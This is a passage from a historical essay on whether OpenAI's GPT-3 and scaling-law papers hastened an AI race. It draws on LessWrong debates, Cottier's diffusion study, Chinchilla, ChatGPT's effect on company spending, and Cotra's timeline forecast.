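A reader of Jones's post asked why neither Google nor DeepMind, which Google's parent company owned, had trained such a model already, since Google had invented the Transformer and GPT-2 had caused a commotion in 2019. The reader wondered whether they had and were keeping quiet. Branwen replied that they had the hardware, the money and the people but didn't share OpenAI's leaders' belief in scaling. He also made this argument in *The Scaling Hypothesis*.

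Branwen described DeepMind as holding a weaker version of the hypothesis. Its leaders thought AGI would need the right algorithms, found one at a time, until researchers had in effect rebuilt a mammal's brain module by module. Each module might be very large, so compute mattered, but mainly as a tool for finding the algorithms. Branwen thought this explained DeepMind's interest in neuroscience, and why it was willing to spend heavily on a design only after the design had proved itself, as with its game-playing system AlphaZero. With secure funding and many of the best researchers, DeepMind saw no reason to hurry. Branwen guessed that its programme would take another decade or two.

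Branwen thought Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative attempt at general intelligence. It had built some very large networks, such as GShard, a mixture-of-experts model that had 600 billion parameters but used only some of them on each token. Branwen thought Google had built GShard mainly to improve Google Translate. He didn't count such models as rivals to GPT-3, because a model that spreads its parameters over many small parts probably doesn't learn the same things as a dense one.

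OpenAI had neither DeepMind's staff nor a patron like Google, and could not win by following DeepMind's approach. Branwen compared it to a start-up betting that it knows an important truth that others reject. If simple designs kept improving with scale, impressive results would bring in money, which would pay for further scaling. He saw OpenAI's for-profit arm as a way to raise that money. If the bet failed, OpenAI would have lost little, because it would have trailed its competitors anyway.

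He wrote that competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". He dismissed Facebook's AI lab and Tesla as uninterested, and doubted that governments would act during the coronavirus pandemic. He called China "a question mark". Its companies seemed more open to AGI than Western ones, but he thought easy money in surveillance and online shopping was drawing them away from it.

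Much of this is an outsider's reading of other people's beliefs. Branwen had no access to internal plans, and much of his evidence came from researchers' publications and tweets. An organisation's public scepticism is weak evidence of what its executives will approve once a competitor has a successful product. Another commenter on Jones's post made this point, saying that a technology executive can easily ask why a competitor has something the company lacks. The reply was that carmakers could have seen for 15 years that electric cars were the future, but had still been very slow to switch.

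Another possible explanation for OpenAI's lead was that Google had no use for GPT-3. One commenter suspected that GPT-3 cost far more to run than Gmail's sentence-completion software and would add little. He or she also doubted that many people at Google could approve a $15 million project. Branwen replied that better representations of text would be worth billions to Google's search and advertising business. If he was right, Google had a commercial reason to build large models whatever its researchers believed about AGI, which weakens his prediction that it would hold back.

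The essay's section on prospects opens with a quotation that supports the same conclusion. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had written that the one real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be built, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already halfway to it. By that reasoning, GPT-3 had shown competitors that such a model could be built, and Branwen's forecast required them to see it working and still not believe it.

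His essay also shows how much the timeline depended on spending. In a footnote, he estimated that a model would need 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute to predict text as well as a person, though he called this extrapolation irresponsible. If the compute used for the largest models kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had recently, somebody would reach that amount in about 2027, but he added that most people expected the trend to break long before then. He then considered the effect of cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone. Such a model would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020, and if costs halved every 16 months, it would cost about $1 billion in 2038. Most of the 11 years between 2027 and 2038 come from a difference in spending, which a race would affect.

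### Was OpenAI making things worse?

In August 2020 the LessWrong user adamShimi asked the forum whether OpenAI's work would unintentionally increase existential risks from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future. Friends had asked him this, usually after talking about GPT-3. He could find only one earlier post on the question, apparently Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, from three years before.

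He listed reasons on each side. OpenAI did far more capabilities research (work that makes AI more able) than safety research, it was advancing the state of the art, and its results would draw people into capabilities research out of wonder or fear for their jobs. On the other hand, it had an excellent safety team, it limited access to its models, and its results showed people the dangers and might move some of them to work on safety. Nobody in the discussion had figures for how many people GPT-3 was leading into either kind of research.

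Some of the first replies were about the wording. The original title asked whether OpenAI was increasing the risks, which some readers took as an accusation. They wanted a question that presumed good intentions, such as whether OpenAI's efforts to reduce existential risk were counterproductive. adamShimi said he had meant to ask about consequences, not motives, and added the word "unintentionally". One commenter felt that the new wording left out a substantial part of the risk and preferred the version about counterproductive efforts, but another struggled to think of anything that only that version covered. The wording mattered because many of the people best placed to answer worked at OpenAI or had friends there, and the tone of the question affected whether they would answer.

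Vaniver, a forum member who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older AI safety organisation, gave the most careful answer. He pointed out that "increasing" needs a baseline, and that the choice of baseline can change the answer. For example, someone asking whether MIRI reduces risk could compare the present with a world where its staff had vanished, where it had closed and they had found other jobs, or where another organisation had absorbed it. They could also ask what would change if MIRI had slightly more or less money.

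adamShimi then chose a baseline in which OpenAI did not exist but its researchers did. That choice matters a good deal for scaling. If the researchers who believed in it had scattered among university groups without large budgets, GPT-3 might have come years later. If they had gone together to a company with more money and less interest in safety, it might have come just as soon and in worse hands. Someone has to guess where they would have gone before the question has an answer.

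Vaniver saw other obstacles too. People discussing an organisation in public are trying to influence it as well as to find out the truth, and it is much easier to name three OpenAI researchers who reduce risk than three who increase it. Indirect effects can also outweigh direct ones. Suppose DeepMind would have built a dangerous AI, but OpenAI, which was founded in response to DeepMind, builds a safe one. DeepMind's own work would then have been harmful, but its existence would have been good for the world. Vaniver preferred to judge particular policies rather than the whole organisation, but his impression of OpenAI was fairly favourable. He thought it devoted a larger share of its technical staff to risks than DeepMind did, though he didn't know whether the share was large enough. He advised people who took safety seriously to consider working there.

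Ben Pace leaned the other way, because he thought anyone trying to build AGI should have to meet a very high standard. Reducing the risk is hard, he thought, and much of the thinking about it had been naive. To him, OpenAI seemed to be trying to reach AGI as fast as possible by a different route from DeepMind's. If that route turned out to be shorter, OpenAI would have brought AGI forward. He also expected to disagree with OpenAI's leaders about what makes AI hard to align with human intentions, which he thought was reason enough for pessimism.

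Yet Pace admired how OpenAI released its models and how it had capped its investors' profits. He thought both decisions went against OpenAI's short-term interest, and they made him more willing to cooperate with it. His admiration is compatible with concern about a race. Restricting access to a finished model limits misuse but doesn't hide the fact that the model works, and people feared that this fact would draw in competitors. Pace said his view was easy to change and depended partly on what would have happened in AI if nobody had founded OpenAI. adamShimi asked a narrower question, which Pace welcomed, about whether anyone would have vindicated the scaling hypothesis as soon without OpenAI.

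### Would others have scaled anyway?

A participant called Veedrac thought that if OpenAI changed direction, larger models would still arrive after a short delay, because the field was already moving towards scale. Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters almost as an afterthought, and Microsoft seemed to have built its 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG mainly to test its training software.

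adamShimi answered with Branwen's claim that nobody else who had the resources was interested. Veedrac replied that the claim was about the wrong motive. Companies might well refuse to bet on scale as a path to AGI, but they could see that bigger models worked better, and they wanted better products. Whether the eventual prize was worth $100 million or $100 trillion made no practical difference to a decision about spending less than $5 million. OpenAI's conviction let it make one great leap, while the others would get there one paper at a time. He put the difference at "a handful of years" at most.

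Branwen accepted that scaling would happen eventually, but denied that obvious improvements get made promptly. He suggested that a project like GPT-3 takes some combination of resources and fanaticism. People with little money must be very determined, but even those with plenty need some conviction, and he thought people with both were extremely rare. His example was AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system. Many companies could have afforded to train such a network years or even decades earlier and would have gained an advantage, but none did. The breakthrough came only when the hardware had become cheap enough for a graduate student.

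Veedrac replied that it is hard to be fanatical without results. Neural networks had little to show before AlexNet, but by 2020 they had a long run of successes, so a company needed far less faith to invest in them. This answers the historical example well, but it also complicates the case for blaming OpenAI, because GPT-3 was one of the successes that reduced the need for faith.

Branwen and Veedrac both expected that a world without OpenAI would reach the same models some years later, but they disagreed about how much those years mattered. Branwen called a handful of years "decisive", because many people's timelines had become so short that a few years were a large part of the time left. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had long projected AGI for about 2028. If he was right, a three-year delay in 2020 would have added more than a third to the time left for safety work, compared with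 6% if AGI was 50 years away. Veedrac granted that the delay could change who owned the technology, but doubted that it was long enough to make a material difference to alignment research. Others replied that scaling early was safer, or that OpenAI was a better leader than the likely alternatives.

### What would have settled the disagreement?

Each forecast could be tested against what companies did next. Jones expected several large companies to make a hundredfold leap in scale, so soon that they would have had to start planning it within weeks of GPT-3. Veedrac's view implied steady growth, with each model a few times larger than the last and companies justifying the expense by their products. Branwen's view implied little large-scale work outside OpenAI for some time, with the few exceptions coming from people who had been converted to the scaling hypothesis. He said he would watch whether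 organisations beyond the "usual suspects", who already included Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and Facebook, began to take part.

In August, Branwen noted that 86 days had passed since the GPT-3 paper without a new dense model even as large as Turing-NLG, and on 26 October he reported that this was still true. But the lack of such a model was weak evidence against Veedrac. A company that decided in June to copy GPT-3 would have had to find the chips, collect the text, write software to train across thousands of processors, train the model and write up the result. It could easily have had nothing to publish by October, and might have chosen not to publish at all. The dates when projects began and the reasons managers gave for approving them would have been much more informative than the dates of papers, but outsiders did not know either.

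Growth before GPT-3 is a better guide to what would have happened without OpenAI than later models are, because later models can't show whether a company was imitating GPT-3 or would have built the same thing anyway. The largest published dense model grew from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in about a year. At that rate, other companies would have reached roughly 190 billion, slightly more than GPT-3, by early 2021. By this crude extrapolation, the delay would have been even shorter than Veedrac suggested. But OpenAI had also built GPT-2, so its example may have inspired much of that growth. Each step was also becoming more expensive, and a company that trains a model as an afterthought might hesitate when the next one costs several million dollars.

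Jones abandoned his predicted timing within nine months, writing that reality had "substantially undershot" his fears. By May 2022, Branwen was reporting in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, so at least some rivals had developed the conviction he thought they lacked.

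## Did a race follow, and did the papers hasten it?

On 26 October 2020, Branwen pointed out that nobody else had yet published a dense model even as large as Turing-NLG. DeepMind was then about to train one larger than GPT-3. The training ran for 920 hours that November and December, but outsiders did not learn of the model until DeepMind announced it a year later as Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. Within about seven months of GPT-3's publication, at least one rival had trained a larger model.

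Other large language models followed GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022. It is harder to establish whether their developers were racing, or whether they would have built the same models without OpenAI's papers. The most detailed evidence comes from Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published in 2022 by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism. Cottier traced how the technology spread to learn how quickly a future, more dangerous system might spread from one developer to the next.

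### Who built the next GPT-3s

Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it is dense, learns to predict text, and takes at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He found ten such models from the two years after GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Made public | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyperCLOVA | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | August 2021 | 178 billion |
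| Megatron-Turing NLG | Nvidia and Microsoft | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | October 2021 | 245 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory (China) | December 2021 | 260 billion |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | January 2022 | 137 billion |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 billion |
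| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | 175 billion |

Developers outside Branwen's "usual suspects" built four of the ten, so by the test he set in 2020, interest in large models had spread. The list would be longer if size alone counted. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, had 200 billion parameters, but its developers trained it on too little text for its size.

Only OPT-175B was a deliberate copy of GPT-3, and it came 23 months after the original. Cottier thinks other developers preferred to outdo GPT-3 or to differ from it, for example by working in Korean or Chinese, because a novel result gets more attention and is easier to publish. EleutherAI, a collective of independent researchers, was the only other group that openly set out to copy GPT-3. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent it chips for free, but too few to match GPT-3's size, and EleutherAI ended up with a model of 20 billion parameters.

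Money was the main barrier for groups like EleutherAI. Rethink Priorities estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, more than twice the estimate that circulated in 2020, or $49 million including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. Meta's copy was much cheaper, at $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in all, largely because it used newer chips. Even so, Cottier was 85% confident that every GPT-3-like model built in those two years had involved a machine learning company worth more than $10 million.

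### When did a model reach 100 times GPT-3's compute?

Most of these models used about as much training compute as GPT-3, even when they had far more parameters. Google's PaLM used the most, at 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or eight times GPT-3's total. That figure comes from multiplying its 540 billion parameters by its 780 billion training tokens and applying the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. For later models, whose developers disclosed less, the table uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI systems.

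| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1 |
| Gopher | December 2020 (end of training) | 5.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.8 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 8 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 160 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 120 |
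| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1,500 |

Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra was probably the first model to pass 100 times GPT-3's compute. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-4 and Gemini as low-precision, and if GPT-4 used 50% more compute than estimated, it passed that mark nine months earlier. Either way, Andy Jones was wrong to forecast in July 2020 that such projects were only months away. Google took about three years and four months, and Facebook's parent, Meta, took four years.

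Jones had seen the failure coming, and by April 2021 he was calling his own post "shrill". He still saw a substantial chance of a model with ten times GPT-3's compute within 18 months, the longest period he thought "months" could cover, but he thought a hundredfold increase was very unlikely. GPT-3 had changed his mind drastically, and he said he had mistaken his own extreme reaction for a typical one. He still believed that companies could afford far larger projects, but persuading the people who held the budgets had turned out to be much harder than he had thought. PaLM, which came about 20 months after his post, used eight times GPT-3's compute, narrowly missing even the tenfold target.

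Companies that waited for better chips also paid less for the increase in scale, perhaps a tenth of what Jones had estimated. At Jones's main price of $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have cost about $364 million in 2020. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, used about 115 times GPT-3's compute by Epoch AI's rough estimate, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

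Branwen thought the same lull supported his own view. In a comment after Anthropic raised its first $124 million in 2021, he accepted that there had been "some imitation and catchup", but said nobody had made a leap beyond GPT-3 like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He attributed this to a lack of belief at the large companies. He thought GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the difference between what researchers were used to spending and what an ordinary industrial research budget could cover. Going much further would take budgets he compared to 10% of the cost of a failed drug candidate. He complained that OpenAI was relying on its past success and turning into a software business.

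His explanation was partly wrong. DeepMind had already trained Gopher when he wrote, and OpenAI finished GPT-4 the following year. Outsiders can't tell whether a company doesn't believe in scaling or is working in secret.

### How Chinchilla changed the contest

There was also a technical reason why models stopped gaining parameters. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published new scaling laws, based on more than 400 training runs, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow at the same rate:

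$$N \propto C^{0.5} \qquad\qquad D \propto C^{0.5}$$

Ten times the compute therefore calls for about 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Under the 2020 laws, it called for about five times the parameters and twice the tokens. The DeepMind team attributed the difference largely to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast a network's adjustments shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made short runs perform worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

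DeepMind tested the new recipe with a model called Chinchilla. It used the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. People took from the paper the rule of using about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had used fewer than two. The next table shows how much the two recipes differ.

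| Compute budget | Following the 2020 laws | Following the 2022 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Same as GPT-3 | 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 51 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 4.4 trillion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 510 billion parameters, 10 trillion tokens |

In 2020 people imagined a scaling race as a series of ever larger networks. After Chinchilla, a developer could pull ahead without adding parameters, so parameter counts no longer showed who was ahead. Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that PaLM would mark the high point in size for dense models, and the evidence since then supports him. Meta trained Llama 3.1, a dense model, with about 15 times PaLM's compute but gave it fewer parameters than PaLM, 405 billion.

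The race also became easier to enter. Rethink Priorities estimated that the new recipe cut the compute needed to match GPT-3 to about a third. A smaller network also costs less per use, which matters a great deal to a company with millions of customers. Data became the scarcer resource. Jones had allowed 10 trillion tokens for a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, but under the new recipe a model with 100 times GPT-3's compute needed that many.

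Chinchilla complicates the case against OpenAI's papers in two ways. First, it showed that rivals who had followed the 2020 laws closely had wasted part of their budgets. Nvidia and Microsoft, for example, trained the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on only about 270 billion tokens. Second, the result that made further spending more attractive in 2022 came from DeepMind, which published it as openly as OpenAI had published the first laws.

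### Cottier's estimate of the acceleration

Cottier did case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, and questioned people who had worked on large language models. He concluded that GPT-3 had sped up work on language model scaling at DeepMind and Google by about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He gave the same figures for how long it would have taken somebody else to reach GPT-3's abilities or discover the scaling laws if OpenAI had not published its papers.

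He first estimated how early GPT-3 was. Using Epoch AI's data on models published before GPT-3, he drew several trend lines through their training compute and noted when each reached GPT-3's level.

| Models in the trend | Date when the trend reaches GPT-3's compute | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, whole deep learning era | October 2021 | 17 | 0.4 |
| Language models, recent "large-scale era" only | February 2021 | 9 | 0.2 |
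| All models, whole deep learning era | February 2023 | 33 | 0.2 |
| Unusually large models only | March 2022 | 22 | 0.1 |
| All models, large-scale era only | October 2026 | 75 | 0.1 |

The weighted average of these delays is 25 months. But a trend line describes the typical model, and GPT-3 was never meant to be typical. Cottier noticed that models with ten times the trend's compute were common, so he also asked when the trend for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute. The answer was late July 2020, only two months after GPT-3. His last figure, 12 months, came from an unnamed researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory. He gave the three figures weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

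$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 = 10.9 \text{ months}$$

By this estimate, GPT-3 came about 11 months early, with a 90% interval of 5 to 17 months. The 25-month figure has a weight of only 30% but contributes 7.5 of the 10.9 months. The other two figures alone average just under five months. The 25-month figure depends on the projection of October 2026, which is hard to believe because it implies that the field would have needed almost seven years to triple the 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP that Google's chatbot Meena had already used in January 2020. Leaving out that projection lowers the first figure from 25 months to 19 and the final estimate from 11 months to 9. Cottier left it out when he calculated how widely the projections varied, and got a standard deviation of 10 months. Including it would have given a standard deviation of 26 months.

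He then lowered his estimate from 11 months to six, judging that the trend lines did not fully reflect the growth in interest in large language models at the leading laboratories since 2018. One of his sources had also not found GPT-3 very surprising. He widened the interval because he knew almost nothing about what DeepMind and Google had been planning.

The witnesses disagreed less than it appears. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind. He also said the people behind Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, well before GPT-3 came out, for use in alignment research. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models there, thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising. In her view somebody would inevitably have reached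 the same scale, since Google had the resources, but she couldn't say when, or whether Google would have made it a priority. The unnamed researcher thought GPT-3 had probably pushed other laboratories about a year ahead. Several groups were already training larger models every few months, the researcher said, but it wasn't clear to everyone that scale was the main reason the models were improving.

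All three accounts are consistent with GPT-3 speeding up a field that was already moving towards scale. Irving's is the most informative, because he worked at one of the two companies at the time. If GPT-3 saved DeepMind six months, DeepMind would otherwise have finished Gopher around June 2021. That delay is much shorter than the "handful of years" Veedrac and Branwen argued over in 2020. It makes Branwen's description of the delay as "decisive" hard to defend unless AGI was extremely close.

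Cottier's method still can't measure how much of the effect came from the papers. Irving did not specify whether the push at DeepMind came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, the paper or the excitement that followed, and Cottier could not separate them either. How early GPT-3 arrived also doesn't show how much it influenced its rivals. It could have come 11 months early without changing their plans, or it could have persuaded a company that would otherwise have held back for years. The baseline also includes any growth that GPT-2 had inspired.

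### What held DeepMind and Google back

Cottier's case studies support one part of the original worry quite strongly. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but he concluded that they hadn't realized how useful models like GPT-3 would be or how predictable the gains from scale were, which is what the two papers showed.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, an essay by a former DeepMind employee written after ChatGPT's release, gives a similar account. DeepMind had become known for solving problems with a clear end point, such as Go and protein folding. GPT-3 had no such end point, because nobody knew in advance how much training would make it useful, and no benchmark captured what it was like to use. An organisation that measured success by papers in leading journals was unlikely to commit heavily to a project that reviewers might dismiss as "just engineering". OpenAI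 had fewer prominent academics and, in 2019, still had to prove itself. The essay is one insider's view in hindsight, but it agrees with Branwen's guess in 2020 that DeepMind lacked only conviction.

Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that made it easier or more likely for others to build models like GPT-3, ahead of donated compute and free software for training on many chips. The timing of that publicity weakens the case against the paper itself. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2% of their peak for more than six weeks after the paper appeared. They rose sharply after 11 July 2020 and peaked in the week of 19 July, as users' samples circulated. The posts that spread furthest on Twitter showed the model writing working software.

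So it was the demonstrations that persuaded most people. Specialists at DeepMind and Google are more likely to have read the paper in May, and some may have heard about the model earlier. Cottier ranked publicity first, but he was very uncertain whether it had influenced any particular decision at the leading laboratories.

### Was ChatGPT the real trigger?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a descendant of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback and offered through a simple chat page, and it owed little to any new scaling result. Other companies responded much faster and more visibly than they had to GPT-3.

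Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" within weeks. The company announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged Google Brain and DeepMind, which had been separate for nine years. The merged laboratory's main task was Gemini. Branwen, in notes he later added to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, says this ended DeepMind's work on Gato, a single model that could play games, chat and control a robot arm. Meta set up a new product group for generative AI in February 2023. About a year later, one forum writer claimed that Meta's researchers had held internal meetings to sound the alarm and that only ChatGPT had convinced them that scaling worked. The second claim can't be entirely right, because Meta had trained its own copy of GPT-3 before ChatGPT existed.

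In January 2023, Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI, which the press put at $10 billion, and in February it added OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. ChatGPT may have made the investment larger or quicker, but it can't have prompted the talks, because newspapers reported on them in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

In May 2022, Branwen expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. He wrote that ChatGPT was a "Sputnik moment" that panicked these companies into dropping their safeguards. He chose the comparison because nobody, even inside OpenAI, had foreseen the reaction.

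The evidence that companies raced and gave up caution for speed is much stronger after November 2022 than before. Google had held back its chatbot LaMDA, then hurried out a competitor within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release. The former DeepMind employee thought Microsoft had rushed its chatbot into Bing under extreme financial pressure. Between 2020 and 2022, by contrast, DeepMind kept Gopher to itself for a year, which a company desperate to be seen in front would not do. The change in behaviour is clear, but the accounts of Google and Microsoft both come from outside observers, and a hurried product launch does not prove that a company skipped safety work on the underlying model.

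ChatGPT affected AI products more than the growth of training compute. Epoch AI examined whether Gemini Ultra, Google's answer to ChatGPT and GPT-4, showed that Google was increasing its training compute faster than before, and found no decisive evidence that it was. Gemini Ultra was consistent with the growth of about five times a year that DeepMind and Google's other laboratories had maintained since 2012. Google was already scaling quickly before ChatGPT appeared, and had trained PaLM eight months earlier. ChatGPT mainly led Google to sell what it built and to concentrate its researchers on one model.

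GPT-3 still contributed to the race, because there would have been no ChatGPT in 2022 without it, but the blame lies with building and selling the models rather than with publishing the papers. If OpenAI had kept both 2020 papers secret but still released ChatGPT, its rivals would very probably have reacted in much the same way, though with less experience of their own to draw on.

### Compute and spending since 2020

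Epoch AI estimated that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In July 2026 it listed the largest known run as Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 1,600 times GPT-3's total. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the biggest single site could complete that many runs every month. That is equivalent to more than 1,300 GPT-3-scale runs a month.

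The compute used in the final training run has also become a poorer measure of a lab's effort. GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to the time a longer run would have taken and to strong market pressure on OpenAI. OpenAI's total spending on research compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Spending on data centres has grown even more conspicuously. The usual measure is capital expenditure, or capex, which covers buildings and equipment. According to the chart site Voronoi, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent a combined $94 billion in 2020. In *Follow the CAPEX*, the technology blogger Fitzgerald (2026) put their spending at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier, and their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion. According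 to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), these four companies and Oracle spent more on capex in the first nine months of 2026 ($557 billion) than their businesses brought in as cash ($543 billion), for the first time since 2011.

The timing of this spending fits the launch of a popular product, ChatGPT, better than the publication of the scaling laws papers in 2020. On Voronoi's figures, the four companies' capex grew by about 32% a year from 2015 to 2020 and by only 24% a year from 2020 to 2024. If they carry out their plans for 2026, it will have grown by about 80% a year from 2024 to 2026, so the steepest rise began about four years after the papers. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, told CIO Dive that both capex and new data centre capacity had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex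 has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* measures from a few months after that launch and finds growth of 70% a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also records a surge in sales of AI computing power in 2023, followed by slower growth of about 2.5 times a year.

Training compute doesn't show a jump after GPT-3 either. Epoch AI found that growth in the compute used to train frontier AI models of all kinds slowed to about fourfold a year around 2018. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed between April 2019 and December 2021, most likely in the middle of 2020. Epoch AI's explanation is that language models had started small and were catching up with the largest systems of other kinds. It notes that DeepMind's Go-playing programs passed 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2017, three years before GPT-3. On this evidence, GPT-3 came near the end of a period of unusually fast growth, not at the start.

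But these trends are too noisy to rule out the acceleration that Cottier estimated. If compute grows four- or fivefold a year, a six-month lead roughly doubles it, and Epoch AI's figures for single models can be wrong by that much. A shift of that size in 2020, with the same growth rate before and after, would not show up in the data.

A head start of a few months can also look enormous in dollars. Suppose that GPT-3 brought the entire build-out forward by six months and that this lead has not shrunk since. Without GPT-3, spending in the third quarter of 2026 would have been what it actually was in the first quarter, about $130 billion by Fitzgerald's figures. GPT-3 would then be responsible for some $80 billion of extra spending in that quarter, though it would have moved the technology forward by only half a year.

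Even that calculation overstates the papers' influence, because a shortage of chips, the correction from Chinchilla and long waits for new data centres could all erode a lead gained in 2020. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its spending plans for 2026 by $5 billion because its suppliers were late with new capacity. A company waiting for capacity gains little from having been persuaded six months sooner.

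By 2026 the companies also had much better reasons to spend than a six-year-old scaling curve, because they could see what their customers paid for and what their competitors were building. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a survey in which none of 180 technology executives at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets. Investors were less confident. In November 2026, 52% of the fund managers in a Bank of America survey expected at least one of the big data centre companies to announce lower capital spending within six months.

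## How far did AGI timelines shorten?

People who say that GPT-3 "shortened timelines" may mean that it made them expect AGI sooner, or that it caused AGI to arrive sooner. A paper can do the first without the second, as an invented case shows:

- Without the paper, forecasters expect AGI in 2060, and it arrives in 2045.
- With the paper, forecasters expect AGI in 2050, and it arrives in 2045.

The paper moved the forecast by ten years but did not change when AGI would arrive. If anything, it did some good by giving people a more accurate idea of how long they had to prepare. A secret project could do the opposite, bringing AGI years closer without changing any published forecast. Nobody knows when AGI would arrive with or without GPT-3, so the available record covers only how people changed their minds.

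### Early changes of mind

Some members of the safety community revised their forecasts within weeks of using GPT-3 or reading about it. In July 2020 the LessWrong user orthonormal wrote in *Developmental Stages of GPTs* that he had previously thought AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution was probably one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. After comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, he thought it might need only more computing power and refinement, and that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be enough.

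Whether AGI needs another breakthrough matters to timelines because nobody can say how long a breakthrough will take. Someone who thinks no more are needed can estimate dates from the price and growth rate of computing power. But orthonormal was extrapolating from two models, and GPT-3 still failed some simple tests completely.

Andy Jones later admitted that he had mistaken his own extreme reaction for a typical one. Readers of the 2020 posts could make the same mistake, because people who have just changed their minds are more likely to write about it than people who haven't. Forecasts from the website Metaculus are no help in correcting for this, because it opened its main question about general AI in August 2020, after GPT-3 had come out.

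### Cotra's estimate

Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy made the most detailed forecast of that year. In September she posted *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) on LessWrong and asked readers for comments on a model of when developers could afford to train "transformative AI". She explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), that the term meant AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

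Cotra started from the human brain, the only known example of general intelligence. Her main method went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate how much computation the brain does per second, and assume that a transformative model would need a similar amount.
2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many pieces of training data a model of that size needs.
3. Estimate how long the model has to work on each piece before it learns whether it did well. For predicting the next word this takes about a second of the model's experience, but for a research project it could take months.
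4. Multiply the three figures to get the training compute, assuming the methods of 2020.
5. Project how fast algorithms will improve, hardware will get cheaper and budgets will grow, and find the year when somebody could pay for the run.

She repeated the calculation with different assumptions about the third step and added other biological comparisons, such as the computation a human brain does in a lifetime and the total done by nervous systems over evolution. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she gave these possibilities a combined weight of 90% and left 10% for the chance that all of them were far too low.

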